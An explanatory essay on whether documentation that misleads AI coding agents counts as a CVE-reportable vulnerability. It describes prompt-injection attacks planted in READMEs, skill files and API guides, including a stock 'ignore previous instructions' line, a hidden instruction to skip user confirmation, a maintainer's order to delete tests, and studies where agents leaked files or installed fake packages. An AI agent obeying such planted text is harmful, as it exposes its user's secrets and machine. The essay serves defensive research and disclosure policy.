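# Should documentation that misleads AI agents count as a reportable security vulnerability?

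## How software flaws are reported and named, and how coding agents read text

Coding agents are language models joined to software that lets them read files, run commands and change code for a user. They read a project's documentation, such as its README, setup guide and programming interface reference, and act on it, often with much the same access to the machine as the person who started them. Hostile, wrong or ambiguous text can therefore cause a security breach even when the project's code has no flaws. The software industry has long had systems for reporting and tracking faulty code, but it is not obvious whether misleading text belongs in them.

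The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier, a CVE ID. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Bug bounty programs pay outsiders who report flaws. Different people run these systems and make the decisions in them, which matters when a flaw is unusual.

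### One flaw, from discovery to bounty

In a hypothetical but typical case, a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source library that unpacks archive files. When an archive contains a file named `../../settings`, version 2.3 of the library writes outside the folder the user chose. Anyone who can get a victim to unpack such an archive can overwrite the victim's other files.

CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre for security flaws, distinguishes in its *Terms and Definitions* between the person who finds a flaw, the person who reports it, the vendor who created or maintains the product, and the deployer who has to install the patch. The CVE Program calls the vendor a "supplier", a term that covers volunteers who maintain a library at weekends as well as companies like Microsoft.

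In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the supplier privately, through a security contact or bounty program if there is one, and allows time for a fix before publishing. CERT/CC's *What is CVE?* recommends private reporting for flaws that are not yet public. Anthropic asks people who find flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, to report them through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programs, to include steps to reproduce the problem, and to allow time for a fix before publishing. The CVE Program imposes no disclosure policy of its own, so the researcher and the supplier decide how long to keep the flaw private.

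The supplier now decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, writes the fix. The identifier comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the right of first refusal to the CNA whose scope fits best, which is often the supplier. A small library seldom has its own CNA, so the request goes to a CNA with a wider scope or to a CNA of last resort, a role that MITRE fills.

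A CNA's refusal to assign an ID is not always final. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, its supervising body (a "Root") must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still private, a reporter who is told there is no vulnerability must use the program's dispute procedure. The party that a record would embarrass therefore often makes the initial decision about whether to create one.

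Suppose the CNA agrees and assigns CVE-1900-0417 (the program sets the year 1900 aside for examples). The CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of making the ID public. The record must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, describe the flaw in prose, link to a public reference and give the flaw's type or cause. The CVE Program recommends using a CWE entry for the type or cause, and here the CNA would choose CWE-22, path traversal. The rules recommend assigning an ID whether or not a fix exists.

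A CVE record does not require a severity score. MITRE tells people who request an ID that CVSS information is helpful, but also explains how to leave it out. To produce a score, someone answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether a user has to do something first, and how much secrecy, integrity or availability the victim loses. A formula then turns the answers into a number. Two competent scorers may well answer the questions differently. The CNA can supply the score, and others can add one after the record is published. The CVE Program's *Terminology* calls organisations with authority to enrich published records in this way Authorized Data Publishers.

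The last step is the bounty, if there is one. A company that runs a bounty program decides which flaws it will pay for, whether each report qualifies and how much to pay. It can pay for a flaw that never gets a CVE ID. Someone who finds a flaw that does get an ID may still be paid nothing, which is likely if the flaw is in a library maintained by volunteers.

The archive case also fixes four words that people in the field often blur:

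- Path traversal is a *weakness*, a type of mistake that programmers have made in thousands of products.
- Its occurrence in version 2.3 of this library is a *vulnerability*.
- The booby-trapped archive is an *exploit*, the means of taking advantage of the vulnerability.
- If somebody sends the archive to a hospital and overwrites its files, the hospital has had an *incident*.

A security incident can occur without a vulnerability, as when a thief uses a stolen password to log in to a system that works as its makers intended. When a coding agent reads a setup guide and deletes its user's files, the user has had an incident, but it is unclear whether any product had a vulnerability and, if so, whether that product was the documented project, the agent, or the model the agent uses.

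### How a coding agent takes in a repository

A repository stores a project's files and their history. An agent has two parts, the model and the harness, and both affect what it does with a repository. The harness is ordinary software that feeds text to the model, requests the user's permission and carries out the model's actions. The agent vendor is the company that ships the model and harness together.

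The harness of OpenAI's agent, Codex, is open source, and one of its engineers has described it in detail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README. The harness first assembles a prompt from the vendor's instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the permissions in force, any standing guidance, the current folder and finally the user's request. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, in this case to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the whole output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

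Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A README that the agent opened early is therefore still in the prompt when the model chooses a command much later, unless the prompt has exceeded the model's length limit and the harness has replaced it with a condensed version.

Coding agents load some files automatically. Codex reads files named AGENTS.md before it does any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It starts with the user's own file, then goes from the top of the project down to the current folder, taking at most one file per folder. It joins these files, up to 32 KiB by default. Anthropic's Claude Code similarly loads every CLAUDE.md file in the working folder and the folders above it at launch, or AGENTS.md files if there are none. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when it accesses another file there.

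Neither list of automatically loaded files includes an ordinary README, though a CLAUDE.md can import one. The agent usually opens a README mid-task, as it would a setup guide, a web page or source code. Most READMEs are written in Markdown, which allows comments that are hidden on the formatted page people see on sites like GitHub. The agent gets the raw file, and `cat` prints those comments too.

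All this text reaches the model as one sequence, and the harness labels its parts. In Codex, each item in the initial prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and file contents are marked as tool output. But these labels do not reliably show who wrote the text. Anthropic delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message, just like what the user types, and in a downloaded repository a stranger may have written that file.

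The labels also do not work as a barrier. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can send a database its query and a visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never treat the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. Under the hood, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts what comes next from all the text so far. Vendors can train a model to give more weight to some labels than to others, which changes how likely it is to obey an instruction but does not guarantee whether it will.

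Firm limits have to come from the harness, and they apply mostly to the agent's actions. On a user's own machine, Codex runs in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The sandbox usually confines it to the current project, and network access is off by default. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* also describes an approval policy for when the agent must stop and ask. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

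Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a codebase the first time it runs there, unless the user has started it non-interactively. In Manual mode, it then requires approval for most edits, commands and network requests, but not for `cat` or `ls`. Hostile text in the project folder can therefore enter the prompt without further approval, and the harness can intervene only when the model tries to act on that text.

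Increasingly, the harness does not ask a person that question. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model acts as a classifier, reviewing actions and blocking those that exceed the user's request or that hostile content seems to have prompted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise in which it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers caught it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in that result, and people may take more care with their own files than with a test environment. Even so, the testers' low detection rate suggests that user approval is a weak safeguard.

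### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read while working, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system. MITRE already lists prompt injection as a type of weakness, *CWE-1427*.

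Documentation suits the technique unusually well because a README is supposed to contain commands, and an agent that opens one while installing software has been told to find and run them. An instruction to email a password file would look more out of place on a web page read by a shopping assistant. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that almost any instruction embedded in documentation looks like part of the job. They edited real READMEs to include instructions to leak private files, and the attack succeeded against one commercially deployed agent in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in their user study noticed the planted text.

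Newer agents have done far better on other tests. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode. But those scenarios ran through a browser integration, and the attackers had tuned them against an older Claude model, so the result does not show that a plausible line in a setup guide would fail too. The two studies do show that the same kind of attack can work nearly always or hardly ever depending on the agent, which is awkward for a system that files vulnerabilities by product name.

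### What "reportable" means

Injection needs an attacker, but an honest maintainer can do similar damage by writing a careless command. The wider term "agent-exploitable documentation" covers both cases. It means text that is meant to explain software but can lead an AI agent reading it to harm its user's security. Whether such text is "reportable" depends on which of three meanings of the word is used.

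"Reportable" can mean *worth telling the maintainer*. An email or a public bug report is enough for that, and hardly anyone would object to reporting a dangerous sentence in a setup guide.

"Reportable" can mean *eligible for an identifier or a bounty*. In that case, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) or the company running the bounty program has to find that the text meets written conditions. That finding leads to a permanent public record against a named product, or to a payment.

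"Reportable" can also mean required by law to be reported. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers to notify authorities of vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Such a duty depends on the statute's definitions, so assigning a CVE ID to a flaw does not create one.

The dispute is mainly about whether documentation should qualify for a CVE ID, a CWE type or a bounty when the project's code has no fault but the documentation can lead a coding agent to harm the security of the agent's user. A related question is whose product the record should be filed against.

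## Five kinds of documentation that can lead an agent into harm

Agent-exploitable documentation ranges from deliberate traps to sentences that nobody would call wrong. Its five kinds differ in who wrote the text, what the writer intended, and whether the text would also mislead a competent human.

| Kind | Who wrote the text, and why | Would it mislead a competent human too? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
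| Hostile project | The project's own author, to cause harm | Sometimes | The setup guide of a new project includes a script that sends the user's passwords to the author. |
| Planted text | An outsider, to cause harm through an honest project's documentation | Sometimes | A stranger proposes an edit to a popular README and the maintainer accepts it. The README now has a "sync your settings" step that uploads private files. |
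| Wrong instruction | An honest maintainer, by mistake | Yes | A guide's cure for a download error is to switch off the check that the server is genuine. |
| Claimable reference | An honest maintainer, who named a package, domain or account that nobody controls | Yes, once an attacker registers the name | An install command names a package that nobody has ever published. |
| Agent-only misreading | An honest maintainer, whose text serves people well | No | A guide to running a project's tests begins "start with an empty database". A developer empties the test database. An agent empties the one that holds customer records. |

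The table has "sometimes" for hostile projects and planted text because some attackers write instructions that would fool anybody, while others hide the text where only an agent will read it. Honest text differs mainly in whether it would also mislead a human reader. If it would, the instruction is wrong and the maintainer ought to correct it for everyone's sake, but if only an agent would misread it, the maintainer may have nothing to correct.

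The human-reader test used here checks whether a developer would take the same harmful step when given the agent's task. The developer knows the tools but is not a security specialist, and sees the page as it normally appears on screen. These conditions are fixed because people would otherwise interpret the test to suit themselves. A specialist would catch more, and so would anyone reading the raw file with its hidden comments.

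Kao and colleagues came closest to running this test. Their 15 participants, mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds at one European university, each reviewed three READMEs and marked sentences to clarify, revise or remove. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews, the reviewer made no comment about the planted instruction. In 40%, the reviewer complained only of grammar or odd phrasing, and in 6.6%, the reviewer expressed vague unease. But nobody had asked the participants to install anything or look for danger. The study shows that people overlook such a sentence when they read for clarity. It does not show whether they would have run the command, and in most cases the test still depends on judgment.

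Intent can be just as hard to establish. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found hidden text in the README of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an open-source model that handles images and text. It instructed coding agents to run the whole download, launch and training sequence "without asking the user for confirmation". They count this as an attack because it removes a safeguard, and they classify text by its effect on the victim, regardless of who wrote it. Yet the maintainers may only have wanted to save users from confirming each step. The project is hostile if they meant harm, but if they meant to help, the case is closer to an agent-only misreading, since the visible README serves people well and only an agent receives the dangerous line.

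### Text written to do harm

Maintainers sometimes target their own users' agents. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction for AI agents to "delete all jqwik tests and code". Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. Nakibly and Babo found that the lead developer of another project, omron-subnet, had added an encoded message urging any language model to buy a certain digital token.

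Such cases are rare, at least among hidden texts. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub for text that the web page hides but an agent receives. In 107 repositories the hidden text addressed AI agents, and most of it only tried to steer what they write or limit what they touch. Four repositories contained attacks, but there were only two different texts, the token message and the LLaVA-OneVision instruction, each of which also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. They found no attacks in 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories.

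The search could not find attacks in plain sight, which may be harder to stop. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI systems. They asked Claude Code to get a freshly downloaded project running. It read ordinary setup notes, installed the project's requirements and hit an error because the project had not been initialised. It then ran the initialisation command given in both the notes and the error message. The command fetched and executed an instruction from a source the attacker controlled, which gave the attacker control of the machine with all the developer's permissions.

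The final instruction was never in the repository, so neither a reviewer nor Claude Code could have read it there. Hall and Engelbrecht's conclusion that the repository contained no malicious code is a little generous, because a script that runs whatever a remote source returns is itself a warning sign, and a careful reviewer who opened it might have objected. But a developer in a hurry would probably have run the same command, so the text could mislead people as well as agents. Hall and Engelbrecht report a single demonstration and no success rate.

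Kao and colleagues provide the fullest measurements for planted text. They call agents' readiness to follow such text the Trusted Executor Dilemma. Their benchmark, ReadSecBench, contains clean and tampered versions of 500 real READMEs, split evenly among five programming languages. Their main target was Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7. For each experiment, they drew three random samples of 200 READMEs. They counted an attack as successful only if private data reached an outside server.

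Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* puts the success rate at about 84% for direct commands. The agent was more likely to skip a step phrased as a suggestion, apparently because it took the step to be optional. Moving the instruction to a linked page raised the success rate at first. Help Net Security reports about 91% for instructions two links away from the README, which is higher than the paper's headline figure of 85%. The rate fell beyond two links. The programming language and the instruction's position in the file hardly mattered.

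The requested action mattered more. In a small side experiment, a README instruction to upload a file succeeded in six of seven attempts, while an instruction to email it succeeded in one of seven. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky, but not other ways of transferring a file.

They also tested four other models (Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in a simulation, where an attack succeeded if the model called a function that would have leaked data. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79%, but they are not comparable with the main results because no data moved. A comparison of four complete agents is more informative. All four tried to carry out the planted instruction, but only Anthropic's agent completed it. OpenDevin, an open-source agent, issued the correct file-transfer command, but its sandbox blocked the connection, so the user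 lost nothing.

READMEs are written for people, but some documentation now goes straight to agents. Context Hub, an open-source tool, supplies agents with guides to programming interfaces contributed by volunteers. In *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Shmueli (2026) tested the effect of hostile guides by writing two false ones, for the payment service Stripe and the banking service Plaid. Each required a nonexistent package and contained an instruction to record that requirement in the project's CLAUDE.md file.

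Claude Code then built a small project from these guides 240 times, with three sizes of Claude model. The results split sharply by size:

- Haiku, the smallest, wrote the fake package into the project's code and dependency list in all 80 of its runs, without a single warning.
- Sonnet did so in 35 of 80 runs. It warned about the package in 38, and in some sessions it both gave the warning and added the package.
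- Opus, the largest, never wrote the package into code or the dependency list. In 15 of its 80 runs, all of them with the Stripe guide, it still recorded the package in CLAUDE.md.

The Opus result is the least obvious of the three. Text planted in one project's documentation can become standing guidance in another project through an entry in CLAUDE.md. Agents keep reading that entry after the hostile guide is gone, and colleagues who copy the project get it too. By then it also looks like the team's own rule.

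Several features of the test favoured the attacker. Shmueli's prompt told the agent to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which most users would not spell out. Shmueli also served the guides from a local disk instead of uploading them to the live service, so no maintainer had to accept them. Nobody registered the packages, and no hostile code ran. Shmueli also develops a competing product. Even so, these limitations do not easily explain the raw counts, particularly Haiku's.

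### What newer agents still follow

Claude Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, so the 85% rate can't be used to predict how often a current agent would leak a file. Later tests have had mixed results.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of harness and model, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Bagmar and Saraf built small projects whose setup files led to a bad package, then simply asked each agent to install everything. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the package before installing it, because a package can run its own code during installation.

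The agents caught blatant misspellings of well-known packages in almost every run. Plausible variants were harder to catch. Cursor installed packages with names like `azurecore`, instead of the real `azure-core`, in 28 of 30 runs, while Opus 4.8 never did.

They were much worse at catching untrusted package sources. When the README directed them to an untrusted package server on the public internet, six of the nine combinations installed from it every time, and the other three refused every time. The same model could behave differently under different tools. Sonnet 4.6 caught this attack in all ten runs under GitHub's Copilot CLI and in none under Claude Code. When the server address was on the user's own machine, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all ten runs under Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 under Copilot CLI.

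Nakibly and Babo tested even newer models and got a more reassuring result. They collected 43 real attacks hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests, and replayed them against three Claude 5.5 models and two GPT-5.6 models. Four of the five models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, carried out all or part of 8 attacks (19%). Each model gave only one response per attack and had only simulated tools, so the test would have missed an attack that needed several steps.

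The two results are consistent once we account for how the attacks are worded. Many of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected are easy to recognise. They are written as urgent system notices that order the agent to hand over secrets, and vendors have trained their models to resist such attacks. Bagmar and Saraf's texts are ordinary setup lines with one bad detail. Bagmar and Saraf cite work by Qu and colleagues in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against strong defences, while the same payload inside documentation succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts. The AI Now Institute likewise reports that an ordinary-looking README passage led Claude Code and Codex to run a hostile file during a security review.

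Documentation can make an agent more willing to run a command that appears in an error message. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's projects, only an error message recommended installing a package. All nine combinations refused to install it in every run, and their transcripts show they noticed that it was missing from the README and the dependency list. In the 0DIN demonstration, Claude Code did run a command from an error message, probably because the setup notes had already listed it.

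Agents can often recognise the danger if someone asks. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it in all ten when the user requested a quick security review. The same may have been true of Kao and colleagues' human reviewers, since nobody had asked them to think about security. The older study's explanation for planted text, that the instruction looks like part of the job, therefore holds up better than its numbers.

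### Wrong instructions

An honest mistake gives a reader even less reason for suspicion. Bagmar and Saraf tested one common mistake, a dependency list that specifies an old package version with a published vulnerability. In 270 runs across ten popular packages, the agents installed the vulnerable version every time.

Opus 4.8 often named the vulnerability afterwards, in 28 of 30 runs under Claude Code and 15 of 30 under Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations never mentioned it. A late warning has some value, because a vulnerable version usually does no harm until somebody exploits it, which gives the developer time to upgrade. The models could describe these vulnerabilities when asked, so the failure was not due to a lack of knowledge. When instructed to check versions against known vulnerabilities, Sonnet 4.6 refused one such package in all ten runs, up from two of ten without the instruction.

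An outdated version number belongs with wrong instructions rather than agent-only misreadings, because people also choose vulnerable versions, though somewhat less often. Bagmar and Saraf ran no human comparison, but they cite a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 changes to software dependencies, in which agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time and people 1.64%.

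The evidence covers only part of this category. Bagmar and Saraf put the version numbers in `requirements.txt`, a list that the installer reads, not in explanatory prose. They did not test the kind of mistake in the table, where a guide recommends fixing an error by turning off a security check. An agent that installs whatever version a list specifies would quite possibly follow that advice too.

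### Claimable references

Claimable references have turned up in real projects, and at least one spread widely without any attacker. Anyone can register an unused name on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering the name `react-codeshift` there in January 2026. Nobody had ever published a package under that name, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. Eriksen's empty package soon began to receive downloads.

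A language model seems to have created the name by combining the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, traced it to a single batch of 47 machine-written "skill" files, instructions that teach an agent a particular task. People then copied the files, adapted them and translated them into Japanese, and nobody checked whether the package existed. An attacker who had registered the name before Eriksen could have delivered code to every agent that followed those files.

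Aikido had found similar cases in an earlier search. It went through every README and package description on npm, extracted the commands that download and run a package in one step, and compared the names with the list of registered packages. In July 2025 it claimed 14 names that nobody had registered. One of them was downloaded 805 times. Aikido acknowledges that this could have been one automated build running repeatedly or dozens of separate developers. The downloads show that somebody or something runs these commands, but not how often it is an agent.

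A claimable reference is an unusual security flaw because its danger can change while the text stays the same. Until someone registers the name, the install command fails. After that, it runs whatever the new owner has published, and the maintainer isn't notified. For example, `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular package `tqdm`, has already been registered, and by Bagmar and Saraf's rough count it appears in more than 960 dependency lists on GitHub.

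It is less clear how an agent treats a package name that nobody has registered. Shmueli's false guides named such packages, and Haiku accepted them every time, while Opus kept them out of the code. But the guides also gave false reasons to trust the names, such as a claim that the payment industry's security standard required the package. An honest maintainer's mistake would lack both those reasons and the oddities that sometimes made Sonnet more cautious.

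A name that an agent invents on its own falls outside the category, since no documentation is at fault. Bagmar and Saraf tested for this with a project that used the package Celery but never named it in its documentation. All seven models worked out the right name in every run. Celery is well known, so this was an easy case, but the result suggests that an invented name becomes more dangerous once somebody writes it down and others copy it.

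### Agent-only misreadings

The evidence for agent-only misreadings is thin. None of these studies gave agents sound but ambiguous documentation and counted the harmful acts that followed. The closest test was a control in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, where every agent installed the right packages for a few harmless projects with ordinary setup files. That is mildly reassuring about routine installation, though Bagmar and Saraf call the control narrow. The control does not cover instructions like "start with an empty database", where the right action depends on something the page omits but a developer on the team would know.

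Firmer evidence shows that people and agents often see different text in the same document. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 102,355 of the two million READMEs they searched, or about 5%. An automated classifier flagged 1,864 repositories whose hidden text might influence an agent, but on inspection 94% of those contained nothing addressed to agents. They contained notes to human editors, markers left by documentation tools, and passages that maintainers had commented out. If a maintainer comments out an unsafe installation command, an agent still receives it. The comment markers should, and perhaps usually do, keep the agent from running the command, but Nakibly and Babo did not test whether agents ever act on such text.

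To count as an agent-only misreading, an incident needs a log showing that the agent read the passage and acted on it, and some reason to think that a competent developer would have read the same passage safely. Stories of agents deleting the wrong files are not enough, because an agent can do that without being misled by documentation.

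## What the CVE rules call a vulnerability, applied to documentation

The CVE Program's current rules for CNAs, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. None of them treats documentation as something that can contain a vulnerability, so a CNA that receives a report about a README has to apply rules written for software. The CNA first decides whether a vulnerability exists, then whether to assign a CVE ID.

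In the CVE Program's rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation, and MAY an option. A CNA that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules can lose its status. But few of the rules that matter for documentation are MUSTs, so two CNAs could give opposite answers to the same report and both comply. The program accepts some of this variation. It expects CNAs to use judgment, and it lets each Root add rules for the CNAs it supervises, as long as they do not conflict with the main ones.

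Version 4.2.0 replaced the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025). Two of its changes affect documentation cases. It gives CNAs more guidance on insecure default settings, and it rewords the rule on imperfect defences.

### Whether documentation meets the definition

The CVE program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts, joined by a semicolon. The first requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviour that make it possible to breach a security policy, whether that policy is stated or only implied. It is unclear whether the second part restates the first or is a separate way to qualify. The ambiguity matters most when an agent does damage by accident, with no attacker involved.

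"Product" is the hardest term in the CVE definition of a vulnerability for documentation to meet. The July 2024 version of the CVE Program's glossary defines a product as a unit of software, hardware or both. Its list of what counts as a product includes services, open source projects, specifications, packages and archives, but not documentation.

A reporter can still draw two good arguments from the list. First, it includes specifications, which are text, so a product need not contain code. Second, a README is part of an open source project, and often of the package or archive that users download, so a flaw in the README is arguably a flaw in the product. But a README only describes existing software, whereas a specification defines how software must behave. The glossary also defines a fix as a change to software, so rewording a README counts as a fix only if the README is part of the software.

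A README that ships with its project probably falls within the term, but the case is weaker for text published separately from the code. A guide on the project's website is at best part of a service, and a tutorial on a stranger's blog is not part of the project's product. The case is stronger for text whose only purpose is to direct an agent, like the skill files that spread the name `react-codeshift`, because those files work much as configuration does. It is stronger still for Context Hub, since that product exists to supply documentation.

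The next requirement is a weakness, meaning a type of mistake. Since August, a CNA can publish a record without naming the type or cause while it lacks that information. Some documentation errors match familiar types. For example, a guide whose instructions turn off a certificate check leaves users as exposed as a program that never makes the check. The mistake in "start with an empty database" is much harder to name.

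Somebody must also be able to exploit the weakness. If following a guide turns off a certificate check, an attacker who controls the network can exploit that, but nobody has exploited anything when an agent misreads a guide and empties the wrong database. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for Erlang and related languages, states this condition explicitly and assigns an ID only if an outside party could realistically trigger the problem.

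Harm is the easiest requirement for documentation to meet. An agent that follows bad instructions can leak keys, alter files or delete records. But under rule 4.1.2, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which excludes much of the text aimed at agents, including most of the hidden messages that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub.

The case for treating misleading documentation as a vulnerability would have been weaker under earlier wording. In 2021, the CVE Program defined a vulnerability as a flaw in a component of software, firmware, hardware or a service. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation still quotes a definition limited to weaknesses in "computational logic", which ordinary prose does not have, and calls that definition the core citation for its decisions. The current rules bind every CNA, so CNAs should not base their decisions on the older definition,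 but a reporter may still run into it.

### Good documentation can remove a vulnerability

Documentation already affects one common decision, whether an insecure default setting is a vulnerability. For example, a database may accept connections without a password when first installed. Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, and the 2026 version recommends that they also consider the documentation. If a default causes surprising behaviour that the documentation does not properly explain, they should treat it as a vulnerability. If the default is widely known and consistently well documented, they may decide that it is not one.

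Two products with the same code and settings can therefore be treated differently under the rules because one has a better manual. This is the best evidence they contain that documentation is part of a product's security. It doesn't show that text alone can be vulnerable, because the vulnerability in these cases is the setting, and the manual only helps determine whether the setting counts as one.

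The rule also assumes that a warning reaches the person who needs it. A coding agent may find the installation command in the setup guide and never open the page that explains the risk. A default that a CNA excuses because the manual documents it well could still expose an agent's user to that risk.

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation gives documentation an even larger role in deciding which flaws count as vulnerabilities. In Elixir, a language in its scope, a developer can mark a module as internal by setting its documentation to `false`. The Foundation does not assign CVE IDs to flaws that an attacker can exploit only by calling such a module directly.

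### Results for the five kinds

The results below assume that the text ships with the project and counts as part of a product. A CNA that rejects this assumption can refuse all five kinds, unless the fault also appears in code or a dependency list.

| Kind | Would it qualify for an ID? | Deciding rule | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile project | No, if the author built the project to do harm. Possibly, if a genuine project turned hostile. | 4.1.7 (MUST NOT) for the first, 4.1.8 (MAY) for the second | Firm for the first, open for the second |
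| Planted text | Possibly | 4.1.8 (MAY) | Open, since the CNA can choose either answer |
| Wrong instruction | Probably, if following it exposes the user to an attacker. No, if it only names a library version whose flaw already has an ID. | The definition, weighed against 4.1.3.5 (SHOULD NOT); 4.2.15 (MUST NOT) for library versions | Moderate, but fairly firm for library versions |
| Claimable reference | Probably | The definition, with 4.2.2.1 (SHOULD) | Moderate, with doubt about how many IDs to assign |
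| Agent-only misreading | Probably not | The definition, weighed against 4.1.13 (MAY) | Weak |

Under rule 4.2.2.1, a CNA that has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability should assign a CVE ID if the flaw is or will be public and falls within the CNA's scope.

Rule 4.2.3 can also help a reporter. It says that CNAs must not base an assignment decision solely on the type of technology, and its examples include artificial intelligence. A CNA therefore cannot refuse a report only because an AI agent is involved. But the rule concerns technology, so it probably does not stop a CNA from refusing because the flaw is in prose.

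Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should err towards assigning a CVE ID, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Documentation produces many such issues. The rule does not help a reporter if the CNA is confident that the issue is not a vulnerability, and because it is a recommendation, it cannot override a MUST NOT.

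### Hostile projects and planted text

Under rule 4.1.7, CNAs must not treat general-purpose, deliberately malicious code as a vulnerability. A virus does what its author intended, and the author won't release a corrected version. The same is true of a new project whose setup guide includes a step that sends the user's passwords to the project's author. Taking the project down would do more good than giving it a CVE ID.

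Rule 4.1.7 covers code, so it applies to a guide that contains a harmful script, whatever the file is called. It arguably doesn't apply if the only hostile part of a project is a sentence in a README, because that is text. But such a sentence probably doesn't meet the definition of a vulnerability anyway, because it is hard to find a weakness where nobody made a mistake.

Rule 4.1.7 fits poorly when a real product becomes malicious. The testing tool jqwik, for example, had ordinary users before its maintainer added the hostile instruction. Rule 4.1.8 fits better because it covers products modified to become malicious, such as those with trojan horses or backdoors, and CNAs may treat these as vulnerabilities. The rule doesn't require the person who made the change to be an outsider. A record could also help jqwik's users, who could stay on a version from before the change.

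Which of these two rules applies can depend on intent, which a CNA would struggle to establish. If the maintainers of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 meant well, rule 4.1.7 does not apply and their hidden line is only unsafe advice.

Planted text is easier to classify. The examples in rule 4.1.8 extend to "similar supply chain compromises", and a harmful edit that a stranger gets into a popular README fits that description. Because the rule uses MAY, a CNA can still decline to call it a vulnerability. It could reasonably argue that a poisoned README is only an incident, since later readers are safe once the maintainer reverses the edit, and there may be no faulty release to replace.

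The best reply is rule 4.2.2.2, under which CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA and the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. Correcting the README does not help a user whose agent has already uploaded private files. That user needs to learn that the README was unsafe between certain dates, then replace passwords and keys. A CVE record could give that warning because it can identify an affected product by date as well as by version. Rule 4.2.2.2 applies only after a CNA has determined that a vulnerability exists, so it is a reason to use the discretion in rule 4.1.8 but cannot replace that discretion.

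A reporter might instead file against the agent for failing to detect the planted text, but Rule 4.1.6 makes this difficult. Under that rule, getting past an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, so it is imperfect but not fundamentally ineffective.

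The 2025 rules also made an exception for a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. The current rules omit that example, which makes a vendor's security claims less useful to someone reporting a vulnerability. It is also unclear how far the rule covers the model itself, whose resistance to hostile text comes from training rather than a separate detector.

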